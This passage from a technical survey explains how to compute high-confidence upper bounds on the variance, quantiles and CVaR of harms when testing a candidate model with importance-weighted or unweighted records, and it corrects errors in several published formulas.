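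Each of the two statements can fail, so δ has to be split between them. Chandak and colleagues' algorithm assigns δ/2 to the upper bound on E[ρR²] and δ/4 to each end of the interval for the mean. If harm can't be negative, the upper end is unnecessary, so the lower end can use the full remaining δ/2. The bound on σ² then holds with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the shape of the distribution, as long as the bounds on the two averages are valid.

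The variance of outcomes with a known range is at most (range)²/4, which occurs when half of the cases are at each extreme. For harms from 0 to 100, this maximum is 2,500. A calculated bound above the maximum can be lowered to it without reducing the confidence level. The lowered bound depends only on the range, not on the records, so the model will pass only if the limit τ is at or above the maximum.

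### Moving the long tail to the harmless side

Large weights widen the bounds on these averages, as they widen Hoeffding's margin in Theia's test. If β gives each recorded choice in a sequence of ten decisions a probability of about 0.1, the combined weight can reach ten billion.

An established way to tighten a lower bound on the average of non-negative values is to replace every value above some threshold with the threshold. This can't raise the average, so a lower bound on the new average is also a lower bound on the true one, and its margin depends on the threshold instead of the largest possible value. The method fails for upper bounds because capping the high values would understate the harms that the bound is supposed to cover.

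Chandak and colleagues get around this by subtracting a constant ξ before weighting and adding it back afterwards:

E[ρX] = E[ρ(X − ξ)] + ξ

Here X is R or R². The equation holds because the weights average 1. If ξ is the largest value that X can take, then ρ(X − ξ) is never positive, and its long tail consists of large negative numbers. Replacing these with a less negative threshold can only raise the average, so an upper bound remains valid. Suppose harm runs from 0 to 1. A record with a weight of 100 and a harm of 1 has a weighted value of 100 before the shift and 0 after it. If the harm is 0 instead, the weighted value changes from 0 to −100. A threshold of −5 would then replace −100 with −5, so the record would lower the average far less. The user chooses the threshold with 5% of the records and computes the bound from the rest, which keeps the threshold independent of the data used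 for the bound.

The shift also offers some protection when important records are missing. Before any truncation, the shifted estimate equals the ordinary estimate plus ξ(1 − w̄), where w̄ is the average weight in the sample. If w̄ is 0.97, the missing 3% counts as if it had the worst possible outcome. A safety test should err in this direction, because a small sample will usually miss a rare case with a large weight.

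### Tests in three simulated settings

The three settings resembled those in UnO's experiments: diabetes treatment, a recommender system and a gridworld. The behavior policy was halfway between the candidate policy and random choice. Chandak and colleagues ran 100 trials and set the permitted failure rate of each bound to 5%.

The split-sample estimate followed the true variance in all three settings. The sample variance of ρR was so far off that it lay outside the plotted range in each. The weighted squared distances did better. They had almost no bias in the recommender and the gridworld, but were visibly biased in the diabetes setting when data were scarce.

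The guaranteed intervals were often much wider than the data seemed to require. Bootstrap intervals were narrower but could miss the true variance in more than 5% of trials. In theory, the excess over 5% shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. As with UnO, 100 trials are too few to confirm that the guaranteed intervals miss the true variance at most 5% of the time, so the evidence for this comes from the proof.

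Two of the three settings are close to the case of a classifier, because they effectively involve one decision per record. The third, a gridworld, has a real sequence of decisions. There the team reduced the noise in each product of two rewards by leaving out the weights of decisions made after the later reward. None of the experiments used the bound to choose or reject a model. UnO's bound, which Chandak and colleagues published later the same year, often needed a tenth as much data.

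### A simpler bound with a fixed center

When only an upper limit matters, there is an easier way that needs just one average. Choose any fixed number c and measure squared distances from c instead of from the unknown mean μ. Since R − c is the sum of R − μ and μ − c, and R − μ averages zero,

E[(R − c)²] = σ² + (μ − c)²

The last term can't be negative, so the variance is at most E[(R − c)²] for every c. From β's records, the user computes an upper bound on the expected value of ρ(R − c)² that fails with probability at most δ, and uses it as the bound on σ². This method doesn't square an estimated mean, and all of δ goes to a single bound.

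The only harm from a poor choice of c is that the bounded quantity exceeds the variance by (μ − c)². An error of 0.1 in c adds 0.01, and an error of 0.03 adds less than 0.001. But c must not depend on the test records, because choosing the c that gives the smallest result on those records would fit the bound to their chance variation. A method like Theia can easily meet this requirement, since it already searches for its candidate on a separate part of the data and can use that part to estimate the candidate's mean, which then serves as c. In the 0.9 example, an estimate from 1,000 search records would have a standard error of about 0.03.

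Either approach can use Hoeffding's inequality for its averages, or a bound that adapts to the observed spread. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, proved one of the second kind. For n independent values in a range of width b, with sample standard deviation s, the true average exceeds the sample average by at most

√(2s² ln(2/δ)/n) + 7b ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1))

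with probability at least 1 − δ. The range enters only the second term, which shrinks much faster than the first. The next table applies both kinds to the 0.9 example, with 10,000 test records that match their expected values exactly, δ = 0.05, weights of at most 1.8 and harms known to lie between 0 and 1. Interval propagation includes the shift but no truncation. The true variance is 0.09.

| Upper bound on the variance | Hoeffding | Maurer and Pontil |
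|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | 0.158 | 0.145 |
| Fixed center, c = 0.9 | 0.108 | 0.093 |
| Fixed center, c = 0.8 | 0.114 | 0.102 |

With Hoeffding's inequality, interval propagation would need nearly 150,000 records to reach the 0.108 that the fixed center gives with 10,000. Most of the looseness in interval propagation comes from the mean. Squaring the estimated mean almost doubles its error here, and interval propagation adds this error to the one in E[ρR²], although the two largely cancel in the data. Using squared distances from a good center preserves that cancellation.

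The two methods are more closely related than they appear in the table. Suppose a user subtracts c from every outcome before applying interval propagation. The mean of R − c is close to zero, so its interval would usually contain zero, and the subtracted term would be zero. The result would then be the fixed-center bound, but computed with a smaller δ, because part of δ went to the mean's interval, which had no effect on the result.

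However, centering can make the values noisier if many large weights belong to harmless outcomes. For example, a record with a weight of 50 and a harm of 0 has a value of 0 in the average of ρR², but 12.5 in the average of ρ(R − 0.5)². The shift also helps here. With c = 0.5 and harms between 0 and 1, the largest possible squared distance is 0.25, and subtracting it before weighting brings that record's value back to 0.

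This approach has a published proof for unweighted data. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2025), in *Sharp Empirical Bernstein Inequalities for the Variance of Bounded Random Variables*, derive an interval for the variance whose formula includes the unknown squared error of the center, then drop that term from the upper limit because it can't be negative. They trace a similar separation to a 2009 proof by Jean-Yves Audibert, Rémi Munos and Csaba Szepesvári. *Second Order Bounds for Contextual Bandits with Function Approximation* (2024) uses a related idea, estimating the total variance of rewards from the squared errors of biased predictions.

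Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas also avoid setting data aside. They compare each outcome with a center computed only from earlier outcomes, so the center improves as records accumulate. The same method works with importance weights, provided that the bound on the average allows each value to depend on earlier records.

Their simulations, with one uniform and two beta distributions, support the two main points. Bounding E[R²] and E[R] separately gave clearly wider intervals. Replacing the estimated center with the true mean hardly changed the upper limits, so the squared error loosens them very little in practice. The lower limits improved noticeably, because calculating them with an estimated center requires subtracting the largest value of (μ − c)² that the data allow.

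This lets a training method treat a variance limit as a limit on a mean. The user defines a new repercussion, (R − c)², and applies the existing held-out test to it with the limit τ. Theia's guarantee carries over, and any better way of bounding a weighted average would also work here. *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (Ryu, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) develops one such bound, based on betting, for choosing between policies. The weaknesses carry over as well. Theia's t-test is already doubtful when a rare harm is missing from the sample, and squaring makes that harm matter more. If c is 10 and most people have a harm of 10, the new repercussion is 0 for each of them but 8,100 for one person with a harm of 100.

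### When the records come from the model itself

No weights are needed when a company has tried out the candidate on a small scale. When τ is the behavior model's own variance, the comparison needs a lower bound on that variance, which can be computed from β's own records without weights.

Maurer and Pontil bound the standard deviation for independent outcomes between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ,

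σ ≤ s + √(2 ln(1/δ)/(n − 1))

The matching lower bound has a minus sign in place of the plus and holds with the same probability. For harms between 0 and 100, the margin is 100 times as large. With 1,001 records and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.077 on the unit scale, so a sample standard deviation of 0.3 gives upper limits of 0.377 on σ and 0.142 on the variance.

The margin doesn't depend on σ, and the proof explains why. Maurer and Pontil first show that the sample variance is unlikely to fall far below the true variance, and that the likely shortfall is proportional to σ itself:

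σ² − σ√(2 ln(1/δ)/(n − 1)) ≤ s²

Solving this inequality for σ and simplifying gives the bound. Applying the formula to the weighted outcomes ρR, even after rescaling them to lie between 0 and 1, would give a valid bound on the wrong variance, that of ρR, which is 0.81 in the first example.

A fixed center can also improve on this bound. With 10,000 unweighted records from a model that gives 90% of people a harm of 1 and the rest none, Maurer and Pontil's 2009 formula limits the variance to about 0.105. Their bound for averages, applied to the squared distances from 0.9, limits it to 0.097. For large samples, according to Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas, the margin of their interval for the variance is at most half as wide as the one from the 2009 formula. Their interval is narrower because it adapts to the actual spread of the squared distances instead of assuming a worst case.

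Statistics textbooks usually give a different interval, based on the chi-squared distribution. If outcomes are normally distributed, (n − 1)s²/σ² follows that distribution exactly, and dividing (n − 1)s² by its δ quantile gives an upper limit for σ². Chandak and colleagues trace concern about using such methods with non-normal data back to 1929. The t-test for a mean becomes reliable in large samples, but the chi-squared interval doesn't, because it assumes that s² varies as much as it would with normal data. If the outcomes have heavier tails, s² varies more than that, however large the sample.

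The chi-squared limit is least reliable when harms are rare. Suppose a model gives 1% of people a harm of 1 and everyone else none. The sample variance then fluctuates about seven times as much as normal theory predicts, so an upper limit with a nominal failure rate of 5% fails about 41% of the time in large samples. In a sample of 100 people, there is a 37% chance that nobody was harmed, in which case s² and the chi-squared limit are both zero and the model would pass any variance threshold.

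## Limiting the median and other quantiles

Measuring squared distances from a fixed center turns a variance limit into a limit on a mean, with a little slack. For quantiles the conversion is exact. The median is at most τ exactly when the probability of a repercussion above τ is at most 1/2, so the repercussion objective becomes

g(θ) = E[1{R > τ}] − 1/2

where 1{R > τ} is 1 if the repercussion exceeds τ and 0 otherwise. For VaR at level α, α replaces 1/2, so a limit on the 95th percentile uses 0.05.

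The proof uses only the definition of the median as the smallest r with F(r) ≥ 1/2. If at most half of the cases exceed τ, then F(τ) ≥ 1/2, so the median is at most τ. Conversely, if the median is at most τ, then F(τ) ≥ 1/2 because a CDF never decreases, so at most half of the cases exceed τ.

A training method can therefore treat a limit on a quantile as a limit on the mean of a yes-or-no variable. That variable is never above 1, however severe the harm, so a quantile limit doesn't require knowing the worst possible value of R, unlike limits on the mean, variance and CVaR.

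### Ties and non-unique medians

An outcome equal to τ counts as acceptable, which can change the result when scores are coarse. Suppose 30% of people have a harm rating of 1, 40% have a 3 and 30% have a 5, so the median is 3. With τ = 3, only 30% exceed the limit and the model passes easily. If the code mistakenly tested R ≥ τ instead of R > τ, it would count 70% and reject the model.

When there is more than one median, the objective uses the lowest. A user who wants every median to be at or below τ can require that fewer than half of the cases exceed τ. The test in the next part already covers this stricter requirement, because a model with exactly half of its cases above τ passes with probability at most δ.

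### Counting exceedances in unweighted data

When the records come from the candidate model itself, the number of outcomes above τ among n independent cases follows a binomial distribution. The model passes if that number is at most k, where k is the largest integer for which

Pr(Binomial(n, α) ≤ k) ≤ δ

With 100 outcomes and δ = 0.05, a limit on the median passes if at most 41 outcomes exceed τ. If exactly half of a model's cases were above τ, 41 or fewer of the 100 outcomes would exceed it 4.4% of the time. Allowing 42 would raise that probability to 6.7%, which is above δ. A limit on the 95th percentile passes if at most one outcome exceeds τ.

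A sample can be too small to pass the test even if none of its outcomes exceed τ. If the true share of outcomes above τ is α, a sample of n has no exceedances with probability (1 − α)ⁿ, and the test can pass only if this probability is at most δ. The last column of the table gives the approximate sample size needed for a 90% chance of passing when the true share above τ is four-fifths of what the limit permits.

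| Limit on | Permitted share above τ | Most exceedances allowed in 100 | Smallest sample that can pass | Sample for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 50% | 41 | 5 | 220 |
| 95th percentile | 5% | 1 | 59 | 3,800 |
| 99th percentile | 1% | cannot pass | 299 | 20,000 |

The smallest samples are a poor choice for planning because a model that meets the limit will often fail the test. For example, a model that exceeds τ in 2% of cases comfortably meets a limit of τ on the 95th percentile, but with 59 records it passes only 30% of the time.

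The exact binomial calculation improves most on Hoeffding's inequality at high quantiles, because Hoeffding's inequality uses the same margin at every level. For the median, Hoeffding's inequality would allow 37 exceedances instead of 41. For the 95th percentile, it needs at least ln(1/δ)/(2α²) records, which is 600 instead of 59, and for the 99th it needs about 15,000 instead of 299. *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits* gives the same formula as a reason for preferring the binomial cut-off.

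The test also yields an upper bound on the quantile. At most 41 of 100 outcomes exceed τ exactly when the 59th smallest is at or below τ, so the 59th smallest outcome is a 95% upper bound on the median. The 99th smallest outcome is a 95% upper bound on the 95th percentile.

### Quantile Risk Control

*Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) presents a general method based on such ranked outcomes. The method computes a lower bound on the whole CDF of a model's losses, which gives simultaneous upper bounds on every quantile and any weighted average of quantiles. The bound comes from the Berk–Jones statistic, a 1979 test of whether data fit a distribution. For any continuous loss distribution, the true CDF at the i-th smallest of n outcomes follows a Beta(i, n − i + 1) distribution. This Beta distribution is narrower for the smallest and largest outcomes, so the Berk–Jones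 bound is tighter in the tails than a DKW band of constant width.

A bound that covers every quantile is looser than necessary when the user needs only one. In an experiment on detecting objects in photographs, Snell and colleagues chose a detection threshold and bounded a high quantile of its loss, repeating this 1,000 times at δ = 0.05. The bound from a single ranked outcome averaged 0.166, compared with 0.179 for Berk–Jones, 0.287 for DKW and 0.968 for a method designed for the mean. The actual quantiles were between 0.13 and 0.16. A user who relies on a single ranked outcome must choose the quantile beforehand, while the Berk–Jones bound still holds if an auditor chooses a different one later.

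The method can bound the average of a range of quantiles, such as those from 85% to 95%, for users who cannot settle on one level. Snell and colleagues tightened the Berk–Jones bound for this purpose by dropping the ranks that do not affect the range. In the object-detection experiment, this lowered the bound only slightly, from 0.189 to 0.182.

The method can also use the same data to choose among m models and compute the bound, provided that each model's bound uses δ/m. With 50 models and δ = 0.05, each median test on 100 outcomes allows at most 34 exceedances instead of 41, and the smallest sample that can bound the 95th percentile rises from 59 to 135. Theia avoids this correction by setting aside data for the final test.

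Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, found the earlier bounds too cautious. Their method guarantees a limit on the quantiles of the next m outcomes instead of those of the whole population. The n past outcomes divide the scale into n + 1 intervals, and if there are no ties, every way of distributing m future outcomes among these intervals is equally likely. With two past and two future outcomes, for example, there are six arrangements, each with probability 1/6. The method moves each future outcome to the top of its interval and calculates the measure for every arrangement, or for a random sample of them. The limit is the value that the measure does not exceed in a fraction 1 − δ of these arrangements.

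In tests with 200 past and 500 future outcomes, Shi and colleagues tuned models to keep the average of the 85% to 95% quantiles below 0.4 with 90% confidence. On the same photographs, Snell and colleagues' range-specific bound succeeded in every trial but left the result 0.309 away from the target on average. The new method succeeded in 90.4% of trials, with an average gap of 0.066. The gain probably comes from targeting one measure instead of many quantiles, because a guarantee for a finite batch is no easier to give than one for the whole population. With 100 past outcomes, the bound on the median of the next 100 would be the 62nd smallest, compared with the 59th for the population median. The method also assumes that losses never rise as the user turns up some setting of the model, which is reasonable for the number of labels a classifier returns but not for most downstream outcomes.

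Neither method solves the off-policy problem. Their losses depend on a prediction and a known label, so anyone can calculate them for a new model from old data, which is not possible for repercussions.

### What importance weights change

With records from the behavior model β, the average of ρ1{R > τ} is still an unbiased estimate of the candidate's exceedance rate. But one exceedance may now count as 0.2 of a case and another as 3, so the total is no longer a binomial count. The limit now depends on the largest possible weight, much as limits on the mean depend on the largest harm.

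Hoeffding's inequality requires

(1/n) Σ ρᵢ1{Rᵢ > τ} + ρ_max √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) ≤ α

With 100 records, a largest weight of 2 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.245, so a median limit passes only if the estimated exceedance rate is below about 0.255. With unweighted data, it could pass at a rate of 0.41. The weighted test is the same one UnO gives if τ is its only key point and all of δ goes to the lower curve. Using five key points and a two-sided band would lower the threshold to about 0.17.

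*PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits* recovers an unweighted sample by rejection sampling, which keeps each record with probability ρ/ρ_max and discards the rest. In the earlier example, β predicts "will engage" 80% of the time with a weight of 0.5, and "will not" 20% of the time with a weight of 3. Rejection sampling keeps a sixth of the first group and all of the second. The kept records are then 40% "will engage" and 60% "will not", as under the candidate. The paper uses them to build prediction intervals, but the binomial test for a quantile limit also applies to them.

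Rejection sampling keeps n/ρ_max records on average. With 100 records and a largest weight of 2, about 50 remain, and a median limit passes if at most 18 of those exceed τ, a rate of 0.36 instead of 0.255. The advantage is much greater for high quantiles. This table gives the minimum number of records needed for a limit to pass when no harm exceeds τ. The figures for rejection sampling are averages, because the number of records kept is random.

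| Limit on | Largest weight | Hoeffding | Rejection sampling, then binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2 | 24 | 10 |
| Median | 10 | 600 | 50 |
| 95th percentile | 2 | 2,400 | 118 |
| 95th percentile | 10 | 60,000 | 590 |
| 99th percentile | 10 | 1.5 million | 2,990 |

Rejection sampling still wastes the records it discards, as the paper notes, and two analysts with the same data may reach different answers. The user must also draw the sample only once, since redrawing until the model passes would invalidate the guarantee. Maurer and Pontil's bound uses every record and adapts to the observed spread. With a largest weight of 2 and no exceedances, it requires about 350 records for the 95th percentile, which is more than rejection sampling requires but far fewer than Hoeffding's inequality does. *Empirical Likelihood for Contextual Bandits* (2019) reports intervals far tighter than those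 from a binomial-based approach, partly because it uses the constraint that weights must average 1. Those intervals are exact only as the sample size approaches infinity, so they suit a quasi-Seldonian method.

If β's probabilities have to be estimated, the errors carry over to the exceedance rate. According to *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits*, the failure rate of its intervals can rise by as much as the average absolute error in the weights. By the same reasoning, an average error of 0.02 would weaken a guarantee about the median from at most 50% of outcomes above τ to at most 52%, which hardly matters, but would weaken one about the 99th percentile from 1% to 3%.

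### Estimating a quantile is a different problem

The test at a fixed τ depends only on how many outcomes exceed τ. Estimating the median also depends on how many outcomes lie near it. For large unweighted samples, the standard error of an estimated p quantile is roughly

√(p(1 − p)/n) / f

where f is the density of outcomes at the quantile. With 100 records, the error for the median is 0.05/f. If harms are spread evenly from 0 to 100, f is 0.01 and the standard error is 5 points. If they are spread evenly from 45 to 55, f is 0.1 and the standard error is half a point.

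The formula fails where the CDF is flat, meaning that no outcomes occur in that range. Suppose 51% of people have a harm of 5 and 49% have a harm of 100. The median is 5, but in a sample of 100 the estimate is 100 about 38% of the time. Even with 10,000 records it is 100 about 2% of the time. A test at any fixed τ from 5 to just below 100 also has difficulty here, but it fails more safely, by returning no model. The true exceedance rate of 49% is so close to the 50% limit that the test would need more than 21,000 records for a 90% chance of passing, and with far fewer it usually won't pass.

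A user without a fixed τ can lower the threshold until the test no longer passes. The lowest threshold that passes is an upper bound on the quantile and fails with probability at most δ. Trying many thresholds requires no correction because the exceedance rate never increases as the threshold rises. If the test passes at some threshold below the true quantile, it also passes at every threshold between there and the quantile, so these errors occur together.

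When the limit is β's median, the user also needs a lower bound on that median. With 100 records from β and half of δ = 0.05 used for this bound, the bound is the 40th smallest outcome. For repeated checks, the band in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* also gives bounds on all quantiles, and these bounds converge to the true values.

Other recent work estimates quantiles but does not bound them for a test of this kind. Much of it relies on the quantile loss, which penalizes a forecast by p for each unit it is too low and by 1 − p for each unit it is too high. The forecast with the lowest average penalty is the p quantile. *Double/debiased machine learning of quantile treatment effects on long-term outcomes* (2026) uses this loss for clinical trials. It predicts the long-term outcome in one dataset from variables it shares with another dataset, then combines outcome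 models with weights in a doubly robust estimate. This could help with repercussions that take years to appear. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) trains a neural network to output any quantile of the outcome for given features. Estimates like these could guide the search for a candidate, but the held-out test would still need one of the bounds above.

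### Does the median suit noisy data?

The advice to use the median when data are noisy does not hold equally well for every kind of noise. Weber and colleagues and Chandak and colleagues both cite Altschuler and colleagues for this advice, and a thesis, *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025), similarly describes off-policy quantile estimates as "robust to outliers". Altschuler and colleagues studied only corrupted records, but "noisy" could also mean that every measurement is slightly off or that real outcomes are sometimes extreme.

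Random measurement errors that average zero leave the mean unchanged but can move the median. Suppose 60% of people have a true harm of 0 and 40% have a true harm of 100, and each measurement has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10. The mean stays at 40, while the median rises from 0 to about 9.7. Errors distort high quantiles more. If everyone has a true harm of 10 and the errors have a standard deviation of 5, the measured 95th percentile is 18.2. For normally distributed data, the median also needs about 57% more records than the mean to reach the same standard error. The median is more precise than the mean only when the errors have heavy tails.

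The advice is best supported when records may be corrupted, although the user has to adjust the test. Suppose that 10% of records, chosen at random, may contain anything. If half of the true harms exceed τ and every corrupted record shows a low value, the observed exceedance rate is 45%. The test must therefore show that the rate is below 45%, which lowers the number of exceedances allowed in 100 records from 41 to 36. If an attacker can choose which records to corrupt after seeing the true harms, the observed rate could be 40%, and the number allowed falls to 31. Altschuler and colleagues found that seeing the true values makes the problem harder only if the attacker can also choose which records to corrupt.

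High quantiles lack this robustness. If 10% of records wrongly show an enormous harm, about 10% of the observed outcomes exceed τ even when nobody was harmed, so a limit on the 95th percentile will almost never pass with a large sample.

Importance weights weaken the protection for the median too. Suppose β makes some prediction 5% of the time, the candidate makes it 50% of the time, and a fifth of the records with that prediction are corrupted. Then 1% of all records are wrong, but they represent 10% of the candidate's outcomes. Off-policy quantile estimates are also sensitive to outliers in ρ, although they are robust to outliers in R. A single record with a weight of 50 among 100 records raises the estimated CDF by 0.5 and can determine the median by itself.

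*Mean-based Best Arm Identification in Stochastic Bandits under Reward Contamination* (2021) objects to replacing the mean with the median merely because the data are corrupted, since the option with the best median may not have the best mean. It develops methods for finding the option with the best mean when some of the data are corrupted, assuming that true outcomes have light tails. For someone who cares about total harm and can defend that assumption, these methods are a better choice than a median limit.

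The advice is dangerous when the extreme records are real disasters, because a median limit ignores them. The user can check whether they are real by investigating each one, which means 100 cases if 1% of 10,000 records are extreme. If the harms are real, a second limit, on the 99th percentile, would restrict how many people suffer them, though not how severe they are.

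## Limiting conditional value at risk

Unlike a quantile limit, a limit on CVaR restricts how severe the worst harms are as well as how many people suffer them. However, a CVaR limit requires much more data than a limit on the mean.

### Why most records barely matter

The usual estimate applies the minimum formula for CVaR to the records:

Ĉ(α) = min over x of { x + (1/αn) Σ (Rᵢ − x)⁺ }

When αn is a whole number, the sample conditional value at risk is the average of the αn largest outcomes. With 10,000 records and α = 0.05, it is the average of the 500 largest outcomes, and the other 9,500 only help determine where the worst 5% begins.

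The examples in this section use these values, with harms between 0 and 1 and δ = 0.05 unless stated otherwise. Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin of 0.012 to the average of all 10,000 records. It would add 0.055 to an average of 500 records, and that margin is a reasonable benchmark for a bound on CVaR.

The estimate is also too low on average, which makes an unsafe model more likely to pass a safety test. For any fixed x, the expression in braces is correct on average, but taking the minimum favors an x where the expression happens to come out low in the sample. For example, if harms are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true CVaR at 5% is 0.975, but with 20 records the estimate is the largest outcome, which averages 0.952.

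### Bounds for harms with a known range

Brown (2007), in *Large deviations bounds for estimating conditional value-at-risk*, gave the first bounds of this kind. If the outcomes are independent, lie between a and b, and have a continuous distribution, then with probability at least 1 − δ

CVaR ≤ Ĉ + (b − a) √(5 ln(3/δ) / αn)

The margin is 0.20 in the standard example, nearly four times the benchmark. It depends on the number of records only through αn, so covering the worst 1% instead of the worst 5% takes five times as many records for the same margin.

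Brown also bounded the error of an estimate that is too high, but with a margin proportional to 1/α instead of 1/√α. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson, 2020) reports that Wang and Gao improved this to 1/√α in 2010, though their method still needs both a and b. Their improvement helps with a lower bound on CVaR, which a user needs only when τ is the behavior model's own CVaR. For a fixed τ, Brown's result is still the relevant one.

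Philip Thomas and Erik Learned-Miller took a different approach in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk* (2019). They started from the lower curve of the DKW band, which can use all of δ. For δ up to 0.5, the true CDF is nowhere more than

ε = √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

below the observed one, with probability at least 1 − δ. In the standard example ε is 0.0122.

The worst distribution that this allows takes a share ε of people from the lowest outcomes and gives them the worst possible harm, b. Its worst fraction α therefore consists of a share ε at b and the worst α − ε of the sample. Averaging the two groups gives

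U = (ε/α) b + (1 − ε/α) Ĉ(α − ε)

Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, present the bound in this readable form. The 2019 paper writes it as a sum over the outcomes sorted from smallest to largest, Z₁ to Zₙ, with Zₙ₊₁ = b:

U = b − (1/α) Σ (Zᵢ₊₁ − Zᵢ) (i/n − ε − (1 − α))⁺

In effect, the bound replaces the mildest part of the sample's worst 5% with b. Here it replaces 0.0122/0.05, or about a quarter of the tail. If every replaced outcome were 0, this would add 0.24 to the estimate, more than Brown's margin. But outcomes in the tail are usually well above 0, so the bound usually adds less.

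Suppose the share of people with a harm above r is (1 − r)⁹. Most harms are then low, with a mean of 0.1, and the VaR at 5% is 0.283 and the CVaR 0.355. If the sample matches the population exactly, the replaced quarter of the tail averages 0.294, and the DKW-based bound is 0.528, compared with 0.557 for Brown's bound. If harms are instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, the DKW-based bound adds 0.011 to the estimate of 0.975, while Brown's bound exceeds the maximum of 1. Brown's bound is tighter when the replaced outcomes average less than about 0.17, as they do when almost everyone has a harm near 0.

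Thomas and Learned-Miller compared their upper bound with Brown's in simulations with seven distributions, and theirs was tighter in most cases, often much tighter. They also proved that their lower bound is always tighter than Brown's. There is no such proof for their upper bound, and its dependence on α becomes a serious weakness for very small tails. The next table gives the number of records that keeps the margin at 0.1 or less for any distribution, compared with about 150 for a mean.

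| | Worst 20% | Worst 5% | Worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown | 10,000 | 41,000 | 205,000 |
| DKW-based, in the least favorable case | 3,700 | 60,000 | 1.5 million |

If ε is at least α, the worst fraction α of outcomes could all be at b, so the DKW-based bound is b. Even if every recorded harm is zero, the bound stays at b until the user has 600 records at α = 0.05, or about 15,000 at α = 0.01. The exact binomial test for quantiles can rule out a tail made up entirely of maximum harms with only 59 records at α = 0.05 and 299 at α = 0.01.

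Tight lower bounds on CVaR are much easier to get, because they don't have to allow for severe harms that the sample missed. From 10,000 records of the (1 − r)⁹ population, using half of δ, the DKW-based lower bound is 0.309, only 0.046 below the true value. When a company compares a candidate with the behavior model, most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the candidate's side.

### Errors in the published formulas

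The upper bound depends on b, the largest possible outcome, because, as derived above, it assigns the harm b to a share ε of people. If the worst possible harm in the (1 − r)⁹ example were 10 instead of 1, the same records would give a bound of 2.7 instead of 0.528. The 2019 paper states that the bound does not depend on b, but *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata* (Thomas, 2020) explains that the sentence should have referred to a, the smallest possible outcome.

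The DKW-based bound doesn't need the lower limit a, which is useful when a few people could benefit enormously, making R very negative. If harms could range from −9 to 1, Brown's margin would be ten times as wide as before, while the DKW-based bound would stay the same.

The errata also correct the paper's definition of CVaR as an integral of VaR. As printed, it averages the mildest fraction α of outcomes instead of the worst. The correct version is

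CVaR = (1/α) ∫ VaR(γ) dγ, with γ running from 0 to α

Thomas reports that the paper's later formulas are correct as far as he knows.

The appendix on UnO by Chandak and colleagues contains a similar mistake. Their CVaR averages the lowest returns G, and their general definition is

CVaR = inf over g of { g − E[(g − G)⁺] / α }

The "inf" should be "sup", the highest value over all g. When α is below 1, the expression in braces falls without limit as g grows, so the printed definition gives minus infinity for every distribution. Changing the sign of G turns the corrected formula into the "inf" formula for harms. The error does not affect the estimator that follows the definition in the appendix, which sets g to the estimated quantile.

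A simpler estimator in the paper's main text can also be inaccurate when records carry large weights. It sums the full contribution of every record at or beyond the quantile and divides by α. In the earlier five-record example, the worst harm was 80 on a scale of 100, and that record's step in the CDF was 0.2. For the worst 5%, the simpler formula gives 0.2 × 80 / 0.05 = 320. The appendix version counts only enough of the record to fill the 5%, and gives 80.

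### Choosing the cutoff in advance

A CVaR limit, like a variance limit, becomes a limit on a mean if the user fixes one number in advance. Since CVaR is the lowest value that x + E[(R − x)⁺]/α can take, for any fixed x

CVaR ≤ x + E[(R − x)⁺] / α

The user chooses x with one part of the data and computes an upper bound on the mean of (R − x)⁺ with the rest. That bound uses all of δ, and it holds even if x was a poor choice. For example, Theia could estimate the candidate's VaR from the search records, set x to that estimate, and then run its ordinary held-out test on the new repercussion x + (R − x)⁺/α with the limit τ.

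An inaccurate x loosens the bound, but only slightly if the error is small, because the expression is flat near its minimum. In the (1 − r)⁹ example, if 6% of people exceed x instead of 5%, the right-hand side is only 0.0014 above the true CVaR of 0.355. Larger errors loosen the bound more, especially when x is too low.

| Cutoff x | x + E[(R − x)⁺]/α |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.797 |
| 0.283 (the VaR) | 0.355 |
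| 0.5 | 0.502 |

A user who is unsure of the VaR should choose a slightly high x. Raising x by 0.1 above the VaR raises the right-hand side by at most 0.1, whereas lowering x by 0.1 below the VaR can raise it by up to 1.9, because each person's excess over x is multiplied by 1/α = 20. A higher x also narrows the range of (R − x)⁺, which reduces the statistical margin.

How much the method gains depends on the bound used for the mean. Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.530, almost the same as the DKW-based bound. But (R − x)⁺ is zero for 95% of people, so its spread is small, and Maurer and Pontil's bound, which is tighter when the spread is small, gives 0.379. If the user sets aside 2,000 of the 10,000 records to choose x, the result rises only to 0.383, plus a small amount because the chosen x is imperfect.

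Theia's t-test would give an even smaller margin, but it is a poor choice here. With 400 test records, only about 20 values would differ from zero, too few to rely on a normal approximation.

### A bound that shrinks with the risk

Mhammedi and colleagues also reduce CVaR to a mean, without setting records aside. They define a new variable Y, which for continuous outcomes is R/α if R is at or above the VaR and zero otherwise. Its mean is exactly the CVaR. Nobody can compute Y from the records, because the true VaR is unknown, but they prove that the average of Y is unlikely to be much higher than Ĉ. An ordinary bound for the mean of Y therefore gives a bound on CVaR. For independent outcomes between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the CVaR exceeds Ĉ by at most

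max{ √(12 CVaR ln(1/δ) / 5αn), 3 ln(1/δ) / αn } + CVaR ( √(ln(1/δ) / 2αn) + ln(1/δ) / 3αn )

The true CVaR appears on both sides of the inequality, so the user has to solve for it, but the margin becomes small when the CVaR is small. Brown's margin, by contrast, depends on the whole possible range of harm, even when the actual harms are mild.

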